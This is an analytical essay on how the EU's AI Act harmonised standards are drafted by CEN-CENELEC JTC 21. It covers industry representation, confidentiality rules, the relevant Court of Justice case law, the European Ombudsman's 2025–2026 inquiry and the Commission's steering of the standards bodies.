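| Main result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from outside industry | About three-quarters "private" |
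| Main weakness | Misses people who do not mention JTC 21 online | No published response rate | "Private" includes charities and standards bodies |

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and adding some people whom others had named. Of these, 54 were from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society, with 29 in other categories. The list may cover less than half of the membership, since the Commission had told the group that more than 200 experts were involved and the committee has since put the figure above 300.

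Consultants sell their knowledge of standards, so they have more to gain than civil servants from mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn. The sample may therefore contain too many consultants. The group missed this, as it saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their role.

The questionnaire is harder to assess. The Commission's account gives neither the number of replies nor the exact categories, and the results are on a platform that only participants can use. If, for illustration, 100 of 300 experts answered and 55 of them came from outside industry, the share of the whole committee from outside industry could be anything from 18% to 85%, depending on the 200 who did not answer. People who care about inclusiveness may also be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

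The Commission's claim also contradicts its earlier position. In its written answer of 8 January 2025 to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still provided most of the participants and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. The membership is unlikely to have changed so much by March.

Both headlines could be true of the same committee, because much of the difference may come from the word "independent". A self-employed consultant could reasonably call herself independent, but Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies because outsiders don't know who their clients are. If all 24 consultants on its list had called themselves independent, they and the members from universities, think tanks and civil society would have made up 42% of the 143 members. That share would have passed half if at least 12 of the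 29 people in other categories worked for public authorities or also counted as independent.

Some people also fit more than one category. Academics told Gornet that they took work from consultancies or private organisations to pay for their time in standardisation. One count could list such a person as an academic and another as a consultant.

Gornet's figure of three-quarters is weaker evidence of industry dominance than it appears, because she counted only government bodies and universities as public. A consumer association is therefore "private" in her data. Multinational companies, including the largest technology firms, made up just under a third of the group. The group also deals with societal questions, so it may attract more people from outside industry than the other groups do.

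None of these counts supports the stronger claim in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) that large US technology and consulting companies often form the majority in standardisation committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from US corporations, which is about 13 people, or 9% of everyone on its list. Even if every consultant had worked for an American client, that share would have been 26%. The claim may be true of particular meetings, since one expert told the campaign group that he had sometimes been the only European in the room.

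National committees decide how each country votes, so the membership lists that some of them publish are better evidence about voting. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In the British one, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and only two from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory put civil society at 4% of the French committee. On these figures, industry has a clearer majority in the national committees that vote than in the European groups that write the text.

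### Who has the time to object

Registering is easy, and many members only read the documents and report back to their employers. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that around 15 people were active across all the working groups. If he is right, companies' share of the hundreds of registered experts is a poor guide to who writes the standards, and a single well-prepared participant can have a lot of influence.

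Gornet interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. She chose them to cover large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities, and promised them anonymity. Ten had joined through AFNOR, so the interviews draw heavily on the French experience. She noticed that the experts gave different accounts of the same events and often used the interviews to promote their own positions. The preprint by Gornet and Herman draws on the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm her findings.

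The interviewees agreed that industry was strongly represented, but disagreed about whether this was a problem. They also described very different working conditions for companies and academics. Large companies have staff who work full-time on standardisation, and some have a chief standardisation officer who decides which drafts matter. An academic usually works alone, pays for travel from uncertain grants and gets no credit from a university, because standards do not list their writers. One academic described following two online meetings at once on two computers.

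These differences affect which objections survive. One expert described how a participant could spend three hours rejecting one wording after another for a single paragraph, until the others gave up and left. A company can pay someone to do this for months. If the academic who proposed a stricter test for bias stops attending, her proposal may lose its only defender, and the minutes might not record that anyone rejected it.

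Companies with offices in several countries can also make one objection look like many. One of Gornet's interviewees described presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from different countries object within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company under the same team leader. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an anonymous expert telling almost the same story, so both accounts may describe the same incident. Others in both studies reported similar behaviour, but so few experts are active that the studies probably share some sources.

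The language of standards is another obstacle for newcomers, who struggled less with the mathematics of AI than with acronyms, document numbers and drafting conventions. An expert with decades of experience once sent a newcomer hundreds of comments on grammar, typing errors and form. Several computer scientists felt out of place because strategy and procedure counted for more than technical knowledge. *Coordinative* discourse in JTC 21 may therefore favour people who know the rules of standardisation over both engineers and trade unionists. *Generative AI and international standardization* similarly argues that full-time standards experts know how to use the procedures and can more easily advance their employers' agendas.

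Participants who come prepared have another advantage early in drafting. A working group often starts with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on, say, human oversight can submit it. Others then have to argue for changes to that text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies want the standard to be close to their own policies so that compliance is easier.

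Small companies share some of these difficulties. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The main problems they list include unequal participation and influence in the committees, high compliance costs and too little time to apply the standards. They suggest that start-ups spend their limited staff and money on their products and leave standardisation to industry associations.

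The study has ties to the AI industry. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, where Dominik Ebel also works. Linda Jäck works for the policy institute of the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* describes the study as the work of the association and the institute. The interviews are good evidence of what AI developers find difficult, but they do not show whether rejected job applicants or hospital patients were missing from the discussion.

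### The four funded stakeholder organisations

EU law tries to correct the imbalance by funding one organisation for each of four interests. Small Business Standards represents small firms, ANEC consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) environmental interests, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) workers. All four follow the work of JTC 21. The European Commission gives their average annual EU grants and their roles:

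| Organisation | Average annual grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| ETUC | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all of the organisations' work on standards, from toys to machinery. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offset the costs of taking part, but Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, considers the funding often insufficient. ANEC's experience gives the group's view some support, because a philanthropic fund, the European AI Fund, helped ANEC recruit the expert who represented it when JTC 21 began.

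Small Business Standards probably holds the most influential of these posts. The working group it convenes drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor organises the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus, but cannot dictate the text. This role is a counterweight to large companies, but less obviously to industry as a whole, because a small maker of recruitment software may dislike an expensive bias test as much as a large one does.

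ETUC and Small Business Standards set up the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. It meets monthly, and its newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. After the questionnaire, the group proposed measures to make participation more equal, but CEN and CENELEC have not published them.

Other organisations have joined the work, including the children's rights group 5Rights, the network of equality bodies Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. According to the European Commission's letter of January 2025, experts in fundamental rights are far more active in this work than in standards for other product safety laws. In March 2024 ANEC and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, held a webinar on the political question of where to draw the line between fundamental rights and standards, though ETUC notes that attendance was by invitation.

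The stakeholder organisations still have no vote and no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, where many texts start. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. A union may therefore first see a draft after company experts have negotiated it at ISO or IEC.

The AI Act does not guarantee balance either. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that Article 40 only requires participants to "seek" a balanced representation of interests. No rule prevents a vote from going ahead when workers or consumers are absent.

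### Does industry presence lead to industry-friendly rules?

The number of company experts is not enough to show that companies get the rules they want. Stronger evidence would be a clause that companies weakened over others' objections and without a good technical reason. Researchers could also compare working groups with different memberships, or check whether the final standards require anything that large companies were not already doing. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asks the Commission to rely on existing industry practice wherever possible, which provides a benchmark for that last test.

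The best-documented case is the dispute over using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, which suggests that numbers and posts did not decide the outcome. The Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act must have contributed to JTC 21's decision.

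The companies may still have gained from the dispute, which held up the work for more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies wanted delay. This is plausible, because small firms need standards more than large ones, which can pay for another way to demonstrate compliance. But it is unproven, and many people without commercial motives also argued about the text at length.

Academics, consumer representatives and small firms told Gornet that large companies removed important words from drafts and resisted metrics by arguing that the field was not mature enough. Critics often cite vague standards as a sign of industry influence, but some civil society experts also opposed fixed thresholds, so the lack of a threshold does not by itself show that companies got their way.

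The alliances also shift. Small firms often want precise instructions, which puts them closer to computer scientists than to large companies. According to Gornet, Chinese companies sometimes side with academics to block American proposals. The researchers Yeung and Shaw argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that politically contested standards need a more open and accountable process. The interviews give them good reason to worry that companies have the opportunity to influence standards, but much less evidence of how often companies succeed.

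Defenders reply that the people who must apply a standard need to help write it. A company that has tested thousands of AI systems knows which measurements are reliable and how much they cost. A committee without this knowledge could require a test that nobody can perform. The European Commission rejects applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because they would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. Even some of the experts Gornet interviewed from outside large companies thought industry's perspective was necessary.

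This is a strong argument for including companies, but a weaker one for letting them outnumber everyone else on the national committees that vote. It also applies to some company representatives more than others. One told Gornet that his team worked entirely on standardisation and covered several fields without specialising deeply in any. Small firms, which must apply the same standards, are often absent.

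People outside industry have relevant technical knowledge too. ANEC's evidence from burns hospitals on hot household appliances is one example. An equality body that handles complaints from rejected job applicants could contribute similarly to a standard on bias, if it can spare someone for 300 hours a year.

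## Public access and accountability in standards drafting

An equality body that cannot spare anyone for 300 hours a year has to follow JTC 21 from outside, as do journalists and job applicants rejected by recruitment software. How much they can learn depends largely on CEN and CENELEC's own confidentiality rules. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission tolerates too much secrecy. Whether the secrecy matters depends on what is supposed to make a standard legitimate.

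### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

An institution is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions, including those they dislike. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two such reasons. Input legitimacy comes from giving the people who must live with a decision, or representatives they elected, a say in it. Output legitimacy comes from dealing effectively with people's problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure. She judges that quality by whether those who run the procedure are competent and accountable, whether outsiders can see what happens, and whether the procedure is open to the interests concerned.

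A standard might limit how far a recruitment program's error rates may differ between men and women. The limit has input legitimacy if elected politicians chose it, and output legitimacy if it reduces discrimination with tolerable drawbacks. It has throughput legitimacy if outsiders could follow the drafters' reasoning, object, and get an answer from someone responsible. How open the committee is does not determine whether it chooses a good limit.

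According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Commission described harmonised standards as "precise technical solutions". Defenders of the standards system mainly argue that, if this is so, people should judge the standards by whether they work. The Commission also defends the procedure, pointing to the public enquiry and to its own assessment before citation.

Critics make arguments about participation and about procedure, and these lead to different demands. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the EU cannot give decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. She objects to who decides, so publishing the minutes would not address her objection. In its own complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory accepted that CEN and CENELEC would write the standards and demanded only openness and a better balance of interests. Schmidt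 counts the consultation of organised interests as throughput legitimacy rather than input legitimacy, since no voter chose the organisations.

Schmidt also argues that good procedure is a poor substitute for the other two kinds of legitimacy, although bad procedure can damage both. If she is right, open records would remove one reason to distrust a standard on bias but would not give the committee a mandate to decide how much bias is acceptable.

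### What outsiders can and cannot see

The main rule, section 10.5 of Part 2 of the publicly available CEN and CENELEC Internal Regulations, states that working documents "should not be made available" outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. CEN and CENELEC standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, but participants treat this rule as binding. The newsletter that ETUC coordinates includes a warning that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

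| Material | What outsiders can get | Rule or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working drafts and comments | Nothing until the public enquiry, and then only the draft | Internal Regulations Part 2, section 10.5 |
| Minutes and lists of participants | Nothing official | Copyright and data protection |
| Experts' employers and clients | Nothing official | The committee's online platform records only the national body |
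| Work programme | Titles and progress of planned standards | Regulation 1025/2012 requires publication |
| Draft at public enquiry | The full text, sometimes for a fee | Internal Regulations Part 2, section 11.2 |
| Finished standard | The full text, usually for sale; after citation, also on request from the Commission | CEN-CENELEC Guide 10; the Court's 2024 judgment |

According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the minutes and lists are uploaded after each meeting to an internal platform where every member can read them.

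A separate code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, binds individual experts. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as committing them to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full clause, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, is narrower. It covers the use of information not in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. Participants seem to read it more broadly. One member from a non-profit told the campaign group that even discussing who was on the committee was not allowed, while many others advertise their membership on LinkedIn.

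Some of this information is hard to find even for people taking part in the drafting. Speakers at meetings give only their name and country, and consultants don't have to disclose their clients. A trade unionist might hear an expert from the Danish delegation oppose a test for bias without knowing who is paying the expert.

JTC 21 publishes more than most standards committees. It has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter, which had reached ten issues when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, released a "dashboard" showing several dozen projects and their progress. He called this highly unusual and attributed it to the intense interest from industry, society and policymakers. But a reader of this material would learn which standards are late and very little about what the drafters disagree on.

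The Commission responds that anyone interested can register with a national body and ask to take part. This is a reasonable answer for organisations that want to influence a draft, but it does not help the public follow one, because anyone who joins to read the minutes also agrees not to share them.

### James Elliott Construction (2016)

The legal argument about this secrecy draws on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The earlier one, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), arose from a youth centre in Dublin built with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt under Irish sales law.

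The contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised standard for this kind of stone. Ireland's Supreme Court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private organisation had written. The Court ruled in October 2016 that it could. A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, because it determines who benefits from the presumption of conformity. The Court added that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, which made it easier to treat the standard as a measure implementing EU legislation.

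The judgment also limited the legal effect of meeting a standard. The presumption helps a product reach the market, but it did not oblige the Irish courts to find that the stone satisfied the contract. By the same logic, an employer or provider could not defeat a rejected applicant's discrimination claim merely by showing that the software met a cited standard on bias.

The case matters to the critics because of the phrase "part of EU law", which raises the question of what else follows from that status. The Court did not decide whether anyone can ask it to annul a standard, and the case did not concern access to drafts or minutes.

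### Public.Resource.Org (2024)

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth described a test related to the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused, which led to the case *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), the dispute centred on an exception for documents whose disclosure would undermine commercial interests, including intellectual property.

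The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to disclose the standards in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the Commission's decision. According to the headnote in the CJEU's *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. People need to be able to find out what the law requires. A parent, for example, may want to check whether a chemistry set meets the relevant safety standard.

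In *Is it really all about the money?*, Olia Kanevskaia, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, calls the decision a landmark. The standards organisations emphasised its limits. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *ECJ* (2024), accepts the public interest in disclosure but is headed with a statement that copyright protection is "not in question". The Court had decided the case without ruling on whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

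The judgment has applied in practice to the AI Act since October 2026, when the Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard. A trade union can now ask the Commission for the text instead of buying it. But the judgment concerned finished standards, and the union can propose a different clause only while a standard is being drafted.

### Must the drafting records be public?

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the reasoning of the 2024 judgment to reach further back. Its argument has four steps:

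1. A cited harmonised standard is part of EU law.
2. The EU must make its law openly.
3. Working documents, minutes and experts' affiliations show how a standard was made.
4. So the public must have access to them.

The group adds that the Commission's central role in the system gives it a duty to secure this access, even though private bodies hold the records.

The two judgments settle that cited standards are law, but it is much less certain that the EU must make all its law openly. The treaties require the Parliament and the Council to debate and vote on draft legislation in public, and the General Court relied on the special openness required of the legislative process when it ruled on trilogue tables in 2018. A harmonised standard, however, implements existing legislation, and the EU does not publish every note that officials write when they implement a law. The treaties' more general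 duty to work as openly as possible falls on EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, which do not include CEN and CENELEC.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission disputes the argument on a different ground, timing. It says that a draft standard has no legal effect before citation and so is not part of EU law, and that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never become part of it. The Commission concludes that the 2024 judgment creates no overriding public interest in disclosing any of these documents.

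The Commission's reading of the judgment is convincing, because the Court was concerned with people who need to know the rules that apply to them, and no one has to follow a draft. The argument is weaker as a reason for keeping drafts secret. A bill in the European Parliament has no legal effect either, and the Parliament publishes it so that people can object before it becomes law. The value choices in a standard on bias are easiest to influence during drafting, which is when, on the Commission's account, the public has the weakest claim to see them.

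The Commission also argues that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it must refuse access unless there is an overriding public interest. National bodies earn money by selling standards, and experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of these members. A free draft that closely resembled the final text could plausibly reduce their sales. Publishing minutes or a list of the companies that attended seems less likely to do so. Data protection is a better objection to publishing individuals' names, but listing only organisations would avoid most of that problem.

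**Conflicts of interest.** The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission objects that these groups' ban on conflicts of interest would shut AI providers out of JTC 21.

This would be a serious cost, but the complaint's specific demands do not require it. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to:

- publish the experts' affiliations
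- make consultants declare their interests and clients
- have minutes and working documents made public
- improve the balance of interests

A Microsoft engineer could stay on the committee under all four. The Commission's own rules also distinguish experts who sit in a personal capacity, who must be independent, from organisations that openly represent an interest. Companies can join expert groups as such organisations, with their names in a public register. The reply is therefore a good argument against copying the independence rule, but it has little bearing on the case for disclosure.

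The best argument for confidentiality, though the Commission did not rely on it, is that experts may bargain more honestly when nobody can quote them. An engineer who privately thinks a stricter robustness test is reasonable might never admit it if her employer's competitors or lawyers could read the minutes. Full publication could also push the real negotiation into private conversations and messages, leaving minutes that record only the results. These are reasons to withhold who said what during the drafting, but poor reasons to withhold the names of the organisations that took part or to keep the comments secret once the standard is finished.

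### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The dispute began in December 2024, when Corporate Europe Observatory was finishing its report on JTC 21 and sent the Commission several questions, including whether the secrecy allowed for democratic control. The Commission answered on 8 January 2025 that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. A week later, Commission officials met two of the group's representatives.

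On 12 May the group sent the Commission a paper by an outside lawyer, who argued that the EU's rule-of-law principles apply to standard-setting. The same day it formally requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before receiving an answer.

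On 28 August, the Commission department in charge of digital policy refused Corporate Europe Observatory's request, writing that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and did not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. EU law on access to documents covers only documents that an institution holds. Yet at least five of the department's officials have a login to the committee's online folders, and the Commission had told the group in January that committee members could find the minutes there. A court might have had to decide whether the Commission "holds" a file that its officials can open, but Corporate Europe Observatory never asked the Commission to review its refusal, which it had to do before it could sue.

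Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and cannot investigate private associations such as CEN and CENELEC, so the inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision of them. The Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, named transparency, inclusiveness and accountability as the inquiry's subjects.

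In her letter to the Commission's president, published as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho asked 13 questions about the Commission's review of the standards, the transparency of the process and the range of people involved. She found the Commission's claim that it was not responsible difficult to reconcile with recent case law, and noted that *James Elliott Construction* requires "detailed monitoring". She also asked to inspect non-public documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations and the results of any interim reviews of the drafts.

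In one sentence of the letter, Anjinho went beyond procedure and wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to deal with "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems as well as technical questions. An EU watchdog thus accepted one of the critics' main claims, that drafting the AI standards partly involves judging how much protection people should have.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the date in Anjinho's letter. It defended confidentiality with the arguments about legal effect, commercial harm and conflicts of interest. It softened its position on responsibility by recognising its "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and explained that its earlier statement had referred to the technical content. It also complained that Corporate Europe Observatory had not told the Ombudsman about the meeting in January 2025 or the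 request for documents.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thanked the Commission for clarifying its supervision but was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the Court, in its 2024 judgment, had not taken a position on whether an overriding public interest might also require the disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had treated the judgment in its reply as supporting refusal. Anjinho's reading is more careful, since nobody in that case had asked for such documents.

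She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle future requests for documents about the drafting.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint, and found no maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three grounds: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it subjects the standards to meaningful review of their substance before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society participation.

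The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline put the request for more openness ahead of the finding in the Commission's favour.

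The Commission can cite the fact that an independent watchdog inspected its files and found no fault with its supervision, while Corporate Europe Observatory can cite the same watchdog's view that the process should be more open. The Commission does not have to follow the watchdog's suggestions, and even if it does, it will be encouraging private organisations to change rules that it says are their internal matter.

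The decision also does not settle the larger argument about legitimacy. Maladministration means that an institution failed to act properly within the system the legislature created. An Ombudsman can therefore find that the Commission checks standards conscientiously without deciding whether a private committee should choose an acceptable error rate. Two of the three grounds for the decision concern the procedure and who takes part in it. The third, the Commission's review of substance, assumes that officials can recognise a good result, which is difficult where the only legal criterion is "appropriate".

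### A public dispute about procedure

The inquiry shows that disputes over the AI standards can spread beyond the committee, but this one was about who drafts the standards and who may observe the drafting. None of the 13 questions was about whether a particular test for bias was too weak or how closely a person should supervise a recruitment system, and none of Corporate Europe Observatory's four demands mentioned a safety requirement.

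Press coverage had the same focus. In January 2025, Euronews (2025) reported the campaign group's finding that few JTC 21 members came from civil society, and quoted a complaint about delegating public policymaking to a private body. The specialist news service MLex later led with the Commission's denial of responsibility in *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*. Both stories covered disagreement about the committee but gave little detail on what its members disagreed on.

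The Ombudsman's mandate partly explains this. She can examine how the Commission supervises a process, but she cannot set an error rate, so anyone who brings a grievance to her has to present it as a failure of administration. For example, a trade union that wanted a minimum review time for rejected applications would have had to complain that it could not find out why the drafters had refused it.

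Confidentiality itself probably explains more of why public criticism focuses on secrecy rather than content. Outsiders can't object to a clause that only the committee has seen, so they object to the lack of published minutes instead. Procedure is also easier to campaign on, because groups that would disagree about whether a standard should require equal error rates or equal precision can all ask for a list of committee members.

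The procedural dispute arose because Corporate Europe Observatory believed that corporate influence was weakening the requirements and wanted the names and minutes to investigate. Its report also described arguments over substance, including the fight over ISO/IEC 42001. By the time the complaint reached the Ombudsman, however, the dispute had narrowed from particular requirements to access to the names and minutes.

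The Ombudsman's inquiry did not politicise the standards very far either. The positions were clearly opposed, but the main actors were one campaign group, the Commission and the Ombudsman. The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened a month after the Ombudsman's inquiry, so critics had a complete draft to attack while the Ombudsman was asking about secrecy. Even so, the two events did not lead to a wider argument about what the draft required.

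The Commission's position can be tested now that EN 18286 has become part of EU law, following its citation in October 2026. Someone could request the minutes of the meetings where the standard was drafted and challenge a refusal in the General Court. The Commission could no longer argue that the standard has no legal effect, but it could still argue that the drafting history has none. A successful request might show which organisations asked for which clauses, and would give the public material to use in disputing the standard's content.

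## The Commission's control over the standards bodies

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to make the standards bodies more open, which assumes that the Commission can influence private organisations it does not run. It has repeatedly influenced their work on AI. It chose which organisations would write the standards, sent officials to their meetings and criticised unfinished drafts. After it pushed for faster work in 2025, some of the leading experts in JTC 21 protested publicly. The committee's members therefore do not have sole control over their procedure or over the decision that a text is good enough.

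### Delegation and orchestration

Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU, which needs the standards bodies' expertise and flexibility but also wants to control rules that have become politically important. How much control the EU has depends on where the bodies' authority comes from.

In delegation, a government grants authority on conditions, supervises its use and can take it back. For example, a ministry delegates when it licenses a garage to test vehicle safety, because the garage can no longer pass or fail cars if it loses the licence. In orchestration, a government enlists an organisation that already has its own authority. The government can influence that organisation only through inducements, such as money, recognition or public criticism. A health ministry that pays a respected medical association to write guidelines is orchestrating, because doctors would listen to the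 association even without the ministry's support.

The EU's relationship with CEN and CENELEC is closer to delegation, because their power to write harmonised standards comes from Regulation 1025/2012, which the legislature can change. Its relationship with the international bodies ISO and IEC is closer to orchestration, because they would continue to operate without EU recognition. Hennessy and Mügge think they would lose some credibility, however.

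The distinction between delegation and orchestration is less clear in practice. CEN and CENELEC are independent associations that rely mostly on their own money and staff, and only about a fifth of their standards support EU legislation. The EU could legally withdraw their authority, but it would then have to find someone else to do the work. Hennessy and Mügge therefore treat the two as ends of a continuum.

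### Hard and soft control

Hennessy and Mügge compared the EU's dealings with CEN-CENELEC, ISO-IEC and ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, which works mainly on telecommunications. They examined more than 50 documents and ten years of annual reports from the European bodies, and attended conferences on AI standards. Between October 2024 and March 2025, they interviewed ten policymakers, standard-setters and civil society representatives, chosen largely by who was willing to talk. The interviews were off the record, so other researchers cannot check them.

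The study identifies eleven tactics in six categories, which range from binding law to informal persuasion:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Formal authority | A 2022 law lets only national standards bodies take decisions on standards the Commission has requested |
| Persuasion and agenda-setting | An EU expert group promoted "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and ISO and JTC 21 later used the concept |
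| Negotiation | Officials bargain over the terms of a standardisation request before issuing it |
| Material support | The Commission and the EFTA countries co-fund the three European bodies |
| Ideational support | The Commission convenes a forum of 55 high-level representatives, and endorses standards by citing them |
| Negative inducements | The Commission withdraws support, threatens to change the law or gives an organisation a smaller role |

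Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has more control over technical standards than its reputation for lagging behind the United States and China suggests. They also see a recent move towards co-optation, in which a public authority takes over private rulemaking, and warn that it could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

The warning is plausible. Companies send engineers to standards committees partly because they expect the participants to decide what the standards say. If they come to see a standard as effectively the Commission's text, they have less reason to contribute to it or to follow it outside the EU. But the study did not measure trust before and after the Commission intervened, and Hennessy and Mügge accept that it is too early to know the effects.

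### How the Commission steered the AI standards

**Leaving out ETSI**

Companies can join ETSI directly, but they take part in CEN and CENELEC through national bodies. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders, and threatened to propose changing the law. That December, the legislature allowed only national bodies to make decisions on standards requested by the Commission, and ETSI later changed its rules to match.

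The Commission addressed its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC, which Hennessy and Mügge call a deliberate demotion of ETSI. By November 2025 ETSI had published or started 56 standards related to AI, but Hennessy and Mügge found none intended to become a harmonised standard under the request.

This decision determined whose votes would count, but it probably reduced the influence of large companies less than the Commission hoped, because a company with offices in several countries can still send staff to JTC 21 through several national bodies.

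Once the standards organisations have accepted a standardisation request, the Commission has no formal power over the content of the standards. The request is therefore its best chance to set conditions. In the AI request, officials included strong references to inclusive drafting and expertise in fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and societal groups take part.

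The Commission replaced the request in 2025, changing the task while the experts were working on it, which is a clear example of delegation. It had good reason, because the first request was older than the law, but the experts had no comparable power to change the Commission's terms.

Seven officials from the European Commission's digital department are registered in JTC 21 as counsellors, who can take part in discussions but not vote. Five of them work in the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the officials' presence helps it identify problems early.

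Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when texts departed from the Act. Because so few sources could confirm this, the study classes officials' role as committee members as "not observed", although it concludes that the EU actively took part in working groups. The Commission supports that conclusion by describing its officials as "actively involved in the discussions".

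A Commission official who advises a working group as a non-voting counsellor may have more influence than a voting member. Suppose the official says that a clause letting each provider decide how much human oversight is enough would not satisfy Article 14. The experts can keep the clause, but they know the official's unit will help assess the finished standard. This arrangement also has a weakness as a safeguard, because officials may be slow to find fault with a text they helped to shape.

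The Commission usually relies on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from its digital department and its research service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft standards against the checklist for citation. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with the way they fitted together.

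The Commission continued its reviews in autumn 2025, when it examined the draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements needed before citation. The drafters then began a comprehensive rewrite. At a JTC 21 meeting that November, officials said they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

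Early assessment saves time, since a committee would otherwise learn about a fatal flaw only after the vote. But it also lets the Commission comment before the public does. If a trade union asks during the enquiry for a clause that officials have already rejected, the drafters have little reason to accept it, and the union may never learn of the earlier advice.

The Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail. This power creates what political scientists call a "shadow of hierarchy", in which private organisations work knowing that a public authority could take over. The 2025 Euronews article *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission might consider temporary "alternative solutions" if the standards were late.

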